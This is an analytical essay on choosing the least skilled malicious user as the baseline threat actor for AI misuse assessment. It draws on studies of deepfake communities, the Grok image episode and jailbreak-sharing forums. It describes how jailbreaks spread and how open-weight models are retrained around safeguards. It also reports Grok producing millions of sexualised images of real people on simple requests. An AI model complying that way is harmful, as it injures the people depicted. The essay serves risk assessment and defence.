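# The least skilled malicious user as the baseline for assessing AI misuse

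## What is a baseline threat actor, and who is the least skilled one?

Before a company releases an AI system, it has to decide whose misuse to worry about. One user might be a teenager who types a sentence into a free image editor and a minute later has a humiliating fake picture of a classmate. Another might be a team working for a government that downloads a model, retrains it on its own material, connects it to hacking software and spends months using it to break into a foreign network. Both are misusing generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. A developer who has prepared carefully for the government team may have done nothing about the teenager.

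The teenager and the government team are both threat actors, meaning people or groups who might deliberately use a system to cause harm. A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about who might cause harm, with what means, and to whom. AI testers adopted threat modeling from computer security. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of how Microsoft tests AI products by attacking them, lists the actor as one component of a threat model, along with the system being tested and the attacker's tactics. Microsoft's testers also imitate users who run into a failure by accident, but those users are not threat actors because they mean no harm.

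A baseline threat actor is the one an assessor must address before considering any others. One proposal would use the least skilled malicious user as the baseline. This person has no technical training, acts anonymously, and is one of a great many. The harms the proposal covers are mostly personal. They include non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent, now often generated by AI. They also include harassment and swatting, which is making a false emergency report that sends armed police to a target.

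A low-skill user can work an ordinary interface or follow a guide but cannot build or modify tools. Their abilities therefore depend on ready-made tools, which are apps, prompts, guides and modified models that someone more skilled has prepared. Some of these are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as refusals, filters, monitoring, identity checks or filtered training data. Other tools start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which its developer cannot recall. An adapter, often called a LoRA, is a small add-on file that specialises such a model, for example to depict a particular person.

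The pool of such users may be growing. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025) lists young people as possible perpetrators of AI-assisted harm as well as victims. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners who deal with online abuse. They worried about teenagers using "nudification" apps and found mainstream models easy to jailbreak with little skill. One imagined a person who had never committed fraud thinking "it's so easy... Why don't I just do it?" These are practitioners' impressions and forecasts, and they don't measure how many people have actually begun to misuse AI.

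### Three meanings of "baseline"

The word "baseline" is confusing because it has three meanings in this field. It can mean a floor, which is the weakest actor an assessment has to cover. It can mean the actor who gets the most weight in the decision. It can also mean the reference point from which an analyst measures added risk.

The proposal is mainly that the anonymous, unskilled user should shape the assessment first, with experts and states considered afterwards. This gives the unskilled user more weight than simply accepting them as a floor. A developer could accept that floor by running one test with an untrained person and noting the result, then base its release decision on what biologists and professional hackers could do. The proposal does not require anyone to think that experts are harmless.

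The weight given to each kind of actor matters partly because it affects which safeguards seem worth having. Friction, meaning added cost, delay or effort, would hardly slow a government team with months to work, but it might well deter a teenager with a passing grudge. The teenager might instead switch to another site, an example of displacement, in which harmful activity moves elsewhere after one site or tool closes or tightens its rules.

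The third meaning needs two more terms. Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task. If someone would succeed with probability *p*₀ without the system and *p*₁ with it, the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. Studies that try to measure uplift often recruit untrained participants, known as novices. Suppose a practised photo editor could already produce a convincing fake nine times in ten, and a teenager one time in ten. An image generator could then give the photo editor an uplift of at most 0.1 and the teenager up to 0.9. Marginal risk is the risk that a release as a whole adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If a dozen free apps already make the same fake, another image generator adds little marginal risk, even if it gives the teenager a large uplift compared with working unaided.

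Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned marginal risk into a procedure of six steps, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The analyst

1. names the threat, including the likely actors and their resources;
2. describes the risk that exists without open-weight models;
3. describes the existing defences;
4. looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk;
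5. asks how easily society could defend against the addition;
6. states the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the list and found six incomplete. They added that this made the six insufficient to show added risk, but did not make them wrong.

They then applied the procedure to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security holes automatically, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the new models too, and nobody had shown malicious users succeeding with open-weight models. They judged it considerable for altered sexual images. Photoshop had long made such images possible, and by 2020 users of a single bot on the messaging app Telegram had generated more than 100,000 of them. Open-weight models added the option of training a model to depict a specific person, and non-experts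 could then use that model far more easily than Photoshop. This second judgement depends on considering low-skill users, since the change would have been modest for a skilled photo editor.

The security half of that comparison is out of date. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, cites Anthropic's decision to keep its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns. The method still works, but the analyst has to choose the reference point. Kapoor and colleagues allow a comparison with the world as it is or with a more restricted release of the same model, and the two can give different answers. Zhang adds that the reference point also depends on the choice of actor. If one laboratory has a trained chemist in mind and another has a beginner, each is "measuring a delta against a different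 zero," even if they seem to be measuring the same risk.

### Ladders of skill

Security analysts have ranked attackers by ability for years, and their rankings are the obvious place to look for the least skilled one. The most finely graded at the bottom is part of STIX, a standard format in which organisations exchange information about attackers. OASIS (2025), the standards body that maintains it, defines seven levels of sophistication:

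- **None:** an average computer user who runs tools without understanding them.
- **Minimal:** someone who uses well-known programs against known weaknesses and relies on others for both the tools and the plan.
- **Intermediate:** someone with the skills of an IT professional, who still uses other people's toolkits but plans the attack alone.
- **Advanced:** someone who writes new tools to exploit publicly known weaknesses.
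- **Expert:** someone who can also attack weaknesses that are not yet known.
- **Innovator:** typically a well-funded team that discovers new vulnerabilities and develops ways to exploit them.
- **Strategic:** a state that can plant vulnerabilities in commercial products before customers receive them.

OASIS deliberately keeps skill separate from resources, since a brilliant attacker may have no money and a barely competent one may have a crime ring's budget. It defines people at the lowest skill level as unable to launch targeted attacks. That makes sense for break-ins, because picking out one company's network and finding a way in takes some skill. It doesn't fit the teenager, who wants to hurt one particular classmate and needs only a photograph to do it.

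In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, sorted attacking operations into five tiers of "operational capacity" to work out how well an AI company must protect its models from thieves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reused the tiers for the theft of research ideas.

| Tier | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget for the operation |
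|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with sensitive access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
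| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The first tier includes anyone less capable than its benchmark, so it covers both the teenager and a hobbyist hacker with some professional training, without distinguishing between them. The difference hardly matters for weight theft, but it matters a good deal for an assessment built around the teenager. Even attackers with low capacity have some chance of success. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated several methods, including social engineering and the use of exposed passwords, as feasible even for amateurs, mainly because of defenders' mistakes.

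RAND's researchers acknowledged that, for simplicity, they had combined funding, expertise, workforce, prior access and infrastructure into one scale. Zhang separates them in a taxonomy of six attributes, each with its own tiers. A complete profile specifies a tier for every attribute. One of his examples, a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology, shows why separate tiers are useful.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The graduate researcher |
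|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into existing interfaces | Redefines what is thought possible | 2 of 5 |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | 3 of 5 |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | A lasting institution | 1 of 5 |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | 2 of 4: a shared university laboratory |
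| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5 |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more | 4 of 5: one to six months |

The researcher knows a lot of biology, has months to work and hardly any money, and is a beginner with AI. (Zhang scores the researcher in the second technical tier, but his description of someone with little experience beyond consumer interfaces fits the first tier better.) "Low-skill" would accurately describe this person's ability with AI but would be badly misleading about their knowledge of biology. A model that explains microbiology adds little for someone who has studied it, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning and logistics. He contrasts the researcher with a criminal gang of five that has more money and technical fluency but knows little about its targets, and may want a model mainly for its factual knowledge.

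A threat actor's funding is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000, which puts them in the two lowest of Zhang's five financial tiers.

The teenager with the image editor would rank lowest on all six attributes, but Zhang designed the taxonomy for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not for such a case. In those same fields, he found that developers' safety policies describe their imagined attackers unevenly or not at all. The proposal also depends on how many people of a given kind exist and whether they can act anonymously, and none of the three ladders includes either factor. RAND's researchers did note that their feasibility scores describe a single operation, and that many attempts raise the chance that one succeeds.

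### The unskilled attacker before generative AI

Unskilled attackers have been called "script kiddies" in computer security since the late 1980s. They run attack programs that other people wrote, often without understanding them and often against whatever machine is vulnerable. The term is an insult, but script kiddies can do real damage. The Anna Kournikova virus, which spread by email in 2001, was made with a ready-to-use virus toolkit. OASIS uses the script kiddie as its example for the "minimal" level.

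A script kiddie still needs an attack tool, which a defender can look for. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who may not need one. The study, conducted with New York City's domestic violence office, examined how abusive partners use technology. It drew on 39 survivors in eleven focus groups and 50 professionals, such as social workers, lawyers and police officers. The 89 participants reported 27 types of attack. Abusers guessed or extorted passwords, read a partner's call records from a shared phone bill, and set up fake profiles. At least 25 participants had come across the exposure of intimate images.

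Very few of these attacks took advanced skill. For more technical attacks, such as those using spyware, the abuser could usually find a ready-made product online. Freed and colleagues used the term "UI-bound adversary" for someone who gets into a victim's device or account as an authenticated user and does harm through the ordinary user interface (UI), without exploiting software flaws. Such a person looks like an ordinary customer in the system. Conventional defences were designed for outsiders, but these attackers often owned the phone or knew the answers to the security questions.

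The study cannot show how common each attack is, because all the survivors were women, most had left the relationship, and the sample came from people already in contact with support services. It does establish that an attack's severity is separate from its technical simplicity. Simple attacks may also be harder to stop. Freed and colleagues point out that a phone network may detect a text message with a forged sender more readily than an ordinary cruel one.

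The idea applies only partly to AI. The teenager using an image editor has not broken into anyone's account, and typing a request into a text box is how the product is meant to be used. A teenager who downloads a nudification app is closer to the script kiddie. In both cases, the knowledge that matters is about the victim, such as where she goes to school and whose opinion she cares about, and rankings of technical skill do not measure it.

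### GPT-2 and the first sorting of AI misusers

In 2019, OpenAI had to consider who would misuse GPT-2, its new text generator, which was impressive for its day. The company released the smallest of four versions in February and held back the largest for nine months, an approach known as staged release. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained the reasoning and sorted malicious actors into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill and few resources, perhaps ideologically motivated or merely curious. The middle tier was people with moderate programming ability who could build a malicious product such as a spam tool. The highest tier was "advanced persistent threats", highly skilled groups with long-term aims, often working for states.

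The example given for the bottom tier was the internet trolls who manipulated Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from the people who talked to it. The trolls fed it offensive phrases, which required no programming, until it produced offensive tweets of its own. Microsoft then took it down.

OpenAI watched public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which had declined by mid-May, but no direct misuse. The people discussing it showed little understanding of machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that threats from the lower tiers were "not as immediate as we previously thought", and OpenAI released the full model.

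This is the best early evidence against starting from the unskilled user, but monitoring public forums can only catch people who talk in public. More important, GPT-2 came without a finished interface, so the least skilled people had little they could use. Solaiman and colleagues warned that "easy-to-use interfaces can enable malicious use from otherwise unskilled actors", and cited as precedents a deepfake app and LOIC, a program for knocking websites offline. They called this a substantial threat whose timing was hard to predict.

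OpenAI also said that it could not devote significant resources to fighting state-backed groups, and it left much of that work to governments, specialist firms and research partners. The lower tiers were easier to observe. On these practical grounds alone, a developer might reasonably start from the unskilled user, whom it has the best chance of seeing and stopping, regardless of who it believes does the most harm.

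*Beyond Release* (2025) says that well-designed interfaces have enormously lowered the barrier for people outside the AI field, and lists easier access for less technical malicious actors among the risks. A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse and block accounts. In 2022, Stability AI offered a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the model itself. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later, and people could then run the model on their own machines, where the company could neither see what they made nor block them.

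## What have deepfake communities shown?

Once people could run image models on their own machines, some used them to make deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images or videos of real people. Most deepfakes are sexual, and most of the people in them are women who never agreed to appear. Until recently, making a convincing deepfake took considerable skill. Someone without that skill could pay a person who had it, ask for a favour, learn, or find a product that would make the image. Researchers have studied all of these routes, so it is possible to check how unskilled, anonymous and numerous the people involved are.

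### Paying someone with the skill

MrDeepFakes was the largest public sexual deepfake community until it closed in May 2025. It combined a video site with a forum where visitors could commission work. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) counted 42,986 sexual videos of about 3,800 people on the site's public pages in late 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views. Very few of the site's users made anything. The forum had some 611,000 accounts, but only 1,880 users had uploaded a video, and 657 of them had uploaded over 95% of the videos.

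Making a good video was hard work. Experienced members told beginners to collect between 3,000 and 15,000 images of the target's face. The community's favourite program was free but so awkward to use that troubleshooting took up half of the threads in the sections on sexual videos. But newcomers got help. Accounts less than 45 days old started 39% of the question threads, four in five questions received a reply, and the median wait was 3.4 hours.

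People who did not want to learn to make deepfakes could pay someone else to make them. Han and colleagues found 830 public requests for paid work, and sellers replied to nearly 95% of them. The average asking price was $87.50, although only 58 posts named a price. Many replies just invited the buyer to talk in private, so nobody knows how many buyers received a video. The site's rules allowed only celebrities as targets, but moderators enforced them loosely. One buyer asked for a video of someone he said was his partner, supplied a few photographs, and reported a week later that he was delighted with the result.

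A price of nearly $90 and a negotiation with a stranger would probably put off a teenager with a passing grudge, but the trade in this kind of skill has since moved to more ordinary places. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a general site for hiring freelancers. Of these listings, 83% advertised features that could produce deepfakes, and some sellers offered to train a custom model. Some of this work may involve willing subjects, since many sellers were aiming at sites such as OnlyFans, where performers sell images of themselves. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examines the bounties that users of a model-sharing site offer to whoever makes the content they want. Nearly half of the requests were for adult content, and about nine in ten deepfake requests targeted women.

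### Doing the work once for everyone

An adapter that depicts a particular person can serve anyone who downloads it, while a commissioned video serves one buyer. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched two sites where people share models, Hugging Face and Civitai. On Civitai they found 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity", 80% of them adapters. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

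Only 2,804 people had uploaded the models. One had uploaded 975, while about half had uploaded just one. Each uploader's models were downloaded more than 5,300 times on average, which suggests that a small amount of skilled work can reach many users. Making a model also took less effort than before. Some uploaders said they had used as few as 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Among the 2,083 deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues examined more closely, 96% depicted women.

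Download counts are a rough measure of use, because one person can download many files and never open most of them. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models, so they inferred each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy". Explicit tags were much rarer, perhaps because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people and uploaders avoided tags that would reveal a violation. Some downloaders surely wanted non-sexual images of celebrities.

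Using an adapter also takes some effort. The user has to install a base model and an interface and then load the file. This is more work than our teenager with the free image editor has to do, and about as much as a script kiddie does to use somebody else's attack program.

### Asking for favours, and learning

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how people acquire these tools. The researchers collected 282,154 comments from a long-running series of threads on 4chan, a message board where posters are anonymous unless they choose a name. The threads were for making and sharing sexual images of real people. They also collected 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI content. Both collections cover 165 days, from June to November 2025. The researchers analysed only the text and did not view the images.

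They sorted the 4chan posts by the writer's role. "Genners" share images they have generated. "Educators" share tools and answer technical questions. "Requesters" ask for images or tools, "socializers" chat and react, and "veterans" have a username or show that they remember the community's past. "Promoters", who advertise commercial apps, appeared mainly on Reddit. The labels apply to posts, so the same person could be a requester in one post and a genner in another.

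Two researchers labelled 400 posts by hand, and the team used these to build software that labelled the rest. On a fresh sample of 200 posts, the software scored 0.85 for roles and 0.68 for actions such as requesting and sharing, on a scale where 1 means no missed or false labels. It found 80,856 genner posts and 3,659 educator posts (1.3% of the total). These counts are probably too low, because most of the software's mistakes were missed labels.

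While 17,702 posts asked someone else to make an image, only 4,975 asked for a resource. Three quarters of the resource requests were for tools for making images oneself, such as models, adapters and prompts.

Genners met 62 of the 17,702 requests for images, or 0.4%. Medeiros and colleagues counted a request as met if a reply contained an image or a resource. Subtracting the image requests from the totals leaves 8,821 others, of which about one in ten were met. The researchers concluded that the community passes on skills more readily than it provides images. They did not ask genners why they ignored requests, and their test would miss images that were sent privately or posted without being linked to the request.

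The success rate depends heavily on the venue and the method of counting. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a 4chan board for adult requests over 41 days in early 2026, after the community in the earlier study had moved to 4chan's adult board the previous November. The researchers found 16,876 requests for sexual images of real people. They counted a request as successful if face recognition found a sexual image of the same person anywhere in the thread, rather than only in a direct reply. By this more generous test, 22.6% of the requests succeeded, so most apparently failed even on a board meant for them. The method misses obscured faces, and it could also credit a request with an image that someone posted for another reason.

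Skilled people willing to spend their time were scarce. Cui and colleagues identified 61 named users who had each posted at least five such images or videos and who together produced a fifth of the 24,105 items in the collection. Some set conditions, and a few demanded the target's name and her relationship to the requester, which ties the image to a real identity and makes the requester more complicit.

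The two 4chan studies also differ on who the targets are. In the threads that Medeiros and colleagues read, requests about celebrities outnumbered requests about private individuals by 6,098 to 190. On the request board, Cui and colleagues judged that 75% of requests concerned people who were not celebrities. Their automatic classifier was right 88% of the time on a test set, so its errors can't explain such a large gap. A better explanation is that the threads centered on celebrity adapters, while requests on the board needed only a single photograph. The request board looks much more like the case of the teenager and the classmate.

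#### How newcomers became makers

Although asking others for deepfakes seldom worked, a determined person could learn to make them. Each new 4chan thread opened with links to the same guides, so newcomers could easily find them. Medeiros and colleagues found that these guides linked to 156 adapters depicting 141 female celebrities and no men, and included instructions for training new ones. One poster asked how to make images of people they knew. Another replied that the celebrity guide worked just as well with other photographs, and claimed to have made an adapter of every girl they knew.

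Educators also answered questions. In one exchange, a user asked for a guide to training an adapter, an educator supplied it, and the user later posted their first image. To see how common this was, Medeiros and colleagues followed the 391 users who had chosen a name. Of these, 172 posted generated images at some point, and 71 of them had started in another role, nearly always as socializers. Of those 71, 40 (56%) had interacted with an educator before posting their first image.

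That association is suggestive, but the study has no control group and does not report how many named users dealt with an educator and never made anything. If half of all regular users had dealt with an educator anyway, a figure of 56% would mean very little. People already determined to make images would also be the most likely to seek out an educator. More than 95% of the posts are anonymous, so the 71 come from a small and talkative minority who wanted to be recognised.

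The study by Medeiros and colleagues undercounts the people who learned, because anyone who had learned before June 2025 appears in the data as a genner from the start. They suggest that 56% may therefore be a lower bound, but the undercount doesn't imply that the share who had help was higher among the people the study missed.

### The less skilled users were elsewhere

Anonymous posters did most of the skilled work on 4chan, although the proposal imagines a person who is both unskilled and anonymous. They wrote 94.5% of the genner posts and 90% of the educator posts. They discussed base models, training data and hardware, and were often rude about commercial apps. Of the reactions to links to these apps, 30% were negative, while about 90% of the reactions to a shared adapter were positive.

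Less skilled users gathered on Reddit, where every account has a persistent username. The most popular specialised model on 4chan was mentioned 1,049 times there and 18 times in the Reddit communities. Reddit users instead discussed nudification apps, which turn a photograph into a fake nude. Medeiros and colleagues found 54 such apps mentioned in 3,683 posts and comments, one of which contained the word "consent".

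This contrast is real but less clear than it looks. Nobody tested the users' abilities, so the researchers inferred skill from the tools that people discussed. They also searched Reddit only for mentions of apps, because its posts were too varied for the method they had used on 4chan. A skilled Reddit user who never mentioned an app would not appear in the results. The 4chan threads also included many unskilled people, who posted 17,702 requests for someone else to make an image. Whether users are anonymous is therefore weak evidence of how skilled they are.

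The apps spread through their own customers. Two thirds of the Reddit users who mentioned an app also posted a referral link, which typically earned them free credits if someone signed up. Much of the promotion came from many people who each posted a little, though some of the accounts were probably automated. The ten most active promoters posted referral links on fewer than 15 days each, and the most active were not the most influential. One post recommending an undressing bot attracted more than 380 replies with referral links.

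In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (USENIX, 2025), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined the business behind twenty nudification websites. They reported commissions of up to 50% for people who brought in customers. Some sites also rented out their technology so that others could open their own sites. Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as six cents an image, while the average custom video on MrDeepFakes had cost well over a thousand times as much.

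People who had never visited these forums could also find the apps. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) lists search engines, advertising platforms and app stores among the technologies that lead people to them. It quotes a letter complaining that searches for undressing apps produced direct links and ranked lists of the best ones, without any warning. Users still had to look for a product whose only purpose was to make fake nude images.

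### What happened with Grok

In the last days of 2025, that stopped being necessary. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the company that owns the social network X, and it has its own account there. Any user could reply to a photograph someone else had posted, mention Grok, and ask it to change the picture. Grok then posted the altered image publicly under the original. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), the feature was free, with daily limits.

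Requests to put women in bikinis grew throughout December. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls both businesses, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

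*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, stresses that Grok complied with simple and direct requests, so users needed no special technique.

Three groups estimated how much of the output was sexual.

| Source | Period | Images examined | What they counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
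| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, chosen at random | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000, without filtering for content | People in minimal attire | 53% | None |

The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, and its reporters then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, drew a random sample, used AI to help classify it, and scaled up the result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 images in that sample were sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children.

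The two totals differ by more than a million, mostly because the groups counted different things. The Center included men and children, and it classed any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Its count also covered two more days, but they added only about 200,000 images of any kind. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that just under two million of the Center's three million images depicted women. That is close to the New York Times figure of 1.8 million images of women, which came from a separate method.

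Sampling error makes little difference to the main result, because with 20,000 random images the margin of error on a share of 65% is less than one percentage point. It matters more for the images of children. Scaling up from 101 cases gives about 23,000, but sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and that range doesn't account for mistakes about age. Neither estimate shows how many of the people depicted had objected or would have objected. Some users asked for pictures of themselves, as Musk had.

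#### How many people took part?

We can learn little about the number of offenders from the number of images, and only AI Forensics published a figure that bears on it. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, the data report behind the policy brief, found that about 8,500 users had requested the 20,000 images in the sample, an average of 2.4 each. If a handful of obsessive users had requested the images, the average would probably have been much higher.

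Dividing 4.4 million images by 2.4 images per user gives nearly two million users, which is an overestimate because Bouchaud collected only some of the images. A user who made fifty might appear in the sample twice, so the true average must be higher than 2.4. The sample also mostly predates the surge and includes people who asked for harmless pictures. It supports the claim that a great many people used the feature, but it doesn't show how many of them misused it.

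The other details fit the proposal's picture of casual, personal harm. Of the posts mentioning Grok for any purpose, 95% were replies, nearly all to someone else's post. Only 6% of the images showed a recognisable public figure. Bouchaud describes teenage girls who asked Grok for an innocent picture of themselves and then found that strangers had asked for degrading ones underneath.

It is harder to say how anonymous these people were. About 30% of those who requested images had a face in their profile picture, and 27% had a recognisable first name in their username. The rest may have felt anonymous, but they were acting in public from accounts that X could identify and suspend. 4chan users were less exposed to one another.

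#### What changed after the restrictions

X began to restrict the feature on 8 or 9 January (sources differ). Grok's account began telling users they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. AI Forensics found that verified users, who generally pay, had accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The rule therefore shut out the users who had made nearly four fifths of the earlier images, at least when they made requests through Grok's account. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly.

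TechSpot pointed out that the rule stopped free users from editing pictures only when they asked Grok in a public reply. They could still edit pictures on X's desktop site or by pressing on an image in X's app, and Grok's separate app had not changed.

On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, and that X would block such images in regions where they were illegal. According to AI Forensics, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10% by 13 and 14 January, so some of the improvement seems to have come before the announcement. A paywall could have changed the mix of users, and xAI may have added filters without saying so, but the data cannot separate these two effects.

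The restrictions were still limited after that. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests to put people in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's website and separate app still generated sexual images in private, and AI Forensics found far more explicit material there than on X. Nobody has measured how many people switched from the public feature to the private one.

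### A skilled forum and a mass product

The New York Times estimated that Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that rate, it took little more than five hours to match the 43,000 videos that MrDeepFakes had accumulated over five years. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it counts a picture of a woman in swimwear the same as a pornographic video. Deepfakes can also hurt people in different ways depending on where they are posted. A Grok image appeared under the victim's own post, where she and her followers would see it. Cui and colleagues found that 4chan images of people who were not celebrities rarely left the thread where they first appeared, and the people in them may never find out.

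Unskilled people wanted the same thing on the forums and from Grok. On the forums, most of them depended on a small number of makers who had no obligation to help, so they had to pay, wait or learn to do it themselves. With Grok, they no longer had to wait. This is the strongest support in these studies for starting an assessment with the least skilled user, because the number of people who want to cause a harm may stay hidden for as long as skilled labour is scarce. Anyone who had judged demand by the output of MrDeepFakes's 657 main uploaders would have badly underestimated how much people would use a free tool that worked at the press of a button.

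The forums suggest, however, that unskilled users depend on more skilled people for their tools. Almost everyone who downloaded a celebrity adapter relied on one of fewer than 3,000 uploaders, and almost everyone who followed a 4chan guide relied on whoever wrote it. Many of these uploaders and guide writers are hobbyists, and some learned only recently from other hobbyists. They are not states or terrorists, but they have skills that the baseline user lacks by definition, and without their help the baseline user of an open-weight model could do much less. Skilled users in the 4chan threads also discussed ways around the safeguards of Grok, a hosted model that accounted for 13% of all mentions of models there.

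Testing an open-weight model when it is released can miss misuse that becomes possible once other people modify it. According to Cui and colleagues, the developers of Wan, an open-weight video model, reported that they had filtered inappropriate material out of its training data. Other people then trained it further on sexual material, and detection software identified Wan as the source of about two thirds of the videos in the 4chan collection. An untrained tester with a free X account and one photograph would have discovered the problem with Grok in about a minute, but might well have found nothing alarming by typing requests into the original Wan, because the version that unskilled people would eventually use did not exist yet.

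## What do jailbreak-sharing communities show?

People could retrain Wan because they had its weights. They can't do that with a hosted model such as ChatGPT, so anyone who wants forbidden output from it needs a jailbreak. Finding one usually takes many failed attempts, but once somebody posts it, others may only need to copy and paste it.

Even skilled users commonly copy jailbreaks. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), an experiment in which participants tried to jailbreak language models, 95.3% of those in the "expert" groups imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree. Participants who asked the model their question without a jailbreak failed every time. How much a shared jailbreak helps an unskilled person depends on how soon they find it and whether it still works by then.

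### A few contributors and many readers

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) documents in detail how jailbreaks spread during ChatGPT's first year. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 places: three Reddit communities, three prompt-sharing websites, two public datasets and six Discord servers, which are chat groups that people join through an invitation link. They found likely jailbreaks mainly through the labels that users had given their own posts. Of the prompts collected, 1,405 were jailbreaks. Three people checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

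The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which posted only one, but 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts to newer models. Shen and colleagues concluded that most contributors were amateurs whose prompts might not work. Commenters often discussed whether the prompts worked, and visitors to one of the websites voted on which were effective, so newcomers did not have to judge for themselves.

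Readers far outnumbered contributors. The Reddit community r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members at the time, and the collection includes jailbreaks from 183 of its accounts, or roughly one member in 74. The community had over 229,000 users when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025).

Most of those people were probably not planning to hurt anyone. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults in mid-2024 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter (231) had tried at least once to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Similar numbers cited entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and wanting a particular piece of information. One wanted help with a gory scene for a book they were writing. The survey asked about attempts,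 so it doesn't show how many succeeded or how many used someone else's jailbreak. It does suggest that wanting to get around a refusal is common and usually harmless, so the membership of a jailbreak forum is a poor measure of how many malicious users there are.

### How jailbreaks spread and expire

Shen and colleagues sorted the 1,405 jailbreaks into 131 "communities", which were clusters of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people. Software compared the text of every pair of prompts and grouped those close enough to be variants of one another.

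Nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters appeared in two places, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The eleven larger clusters averaged seven places, 24 accounts and 208 days. A likely reason is that people repost and adapt only the jailbreaks that work.

New jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023 the websites became the main source and supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreaks in the collection. Some users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and offer both as a service, a ready-made tool much like a nudification app, so visitors didn't even have to copy and paste the jailbreak.

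The researchers tested how well the jailbreaks worked by combining five from each of the eleven large clusters with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade. They tried the resulting prompts on three successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and counted how often the model gave a real answer.

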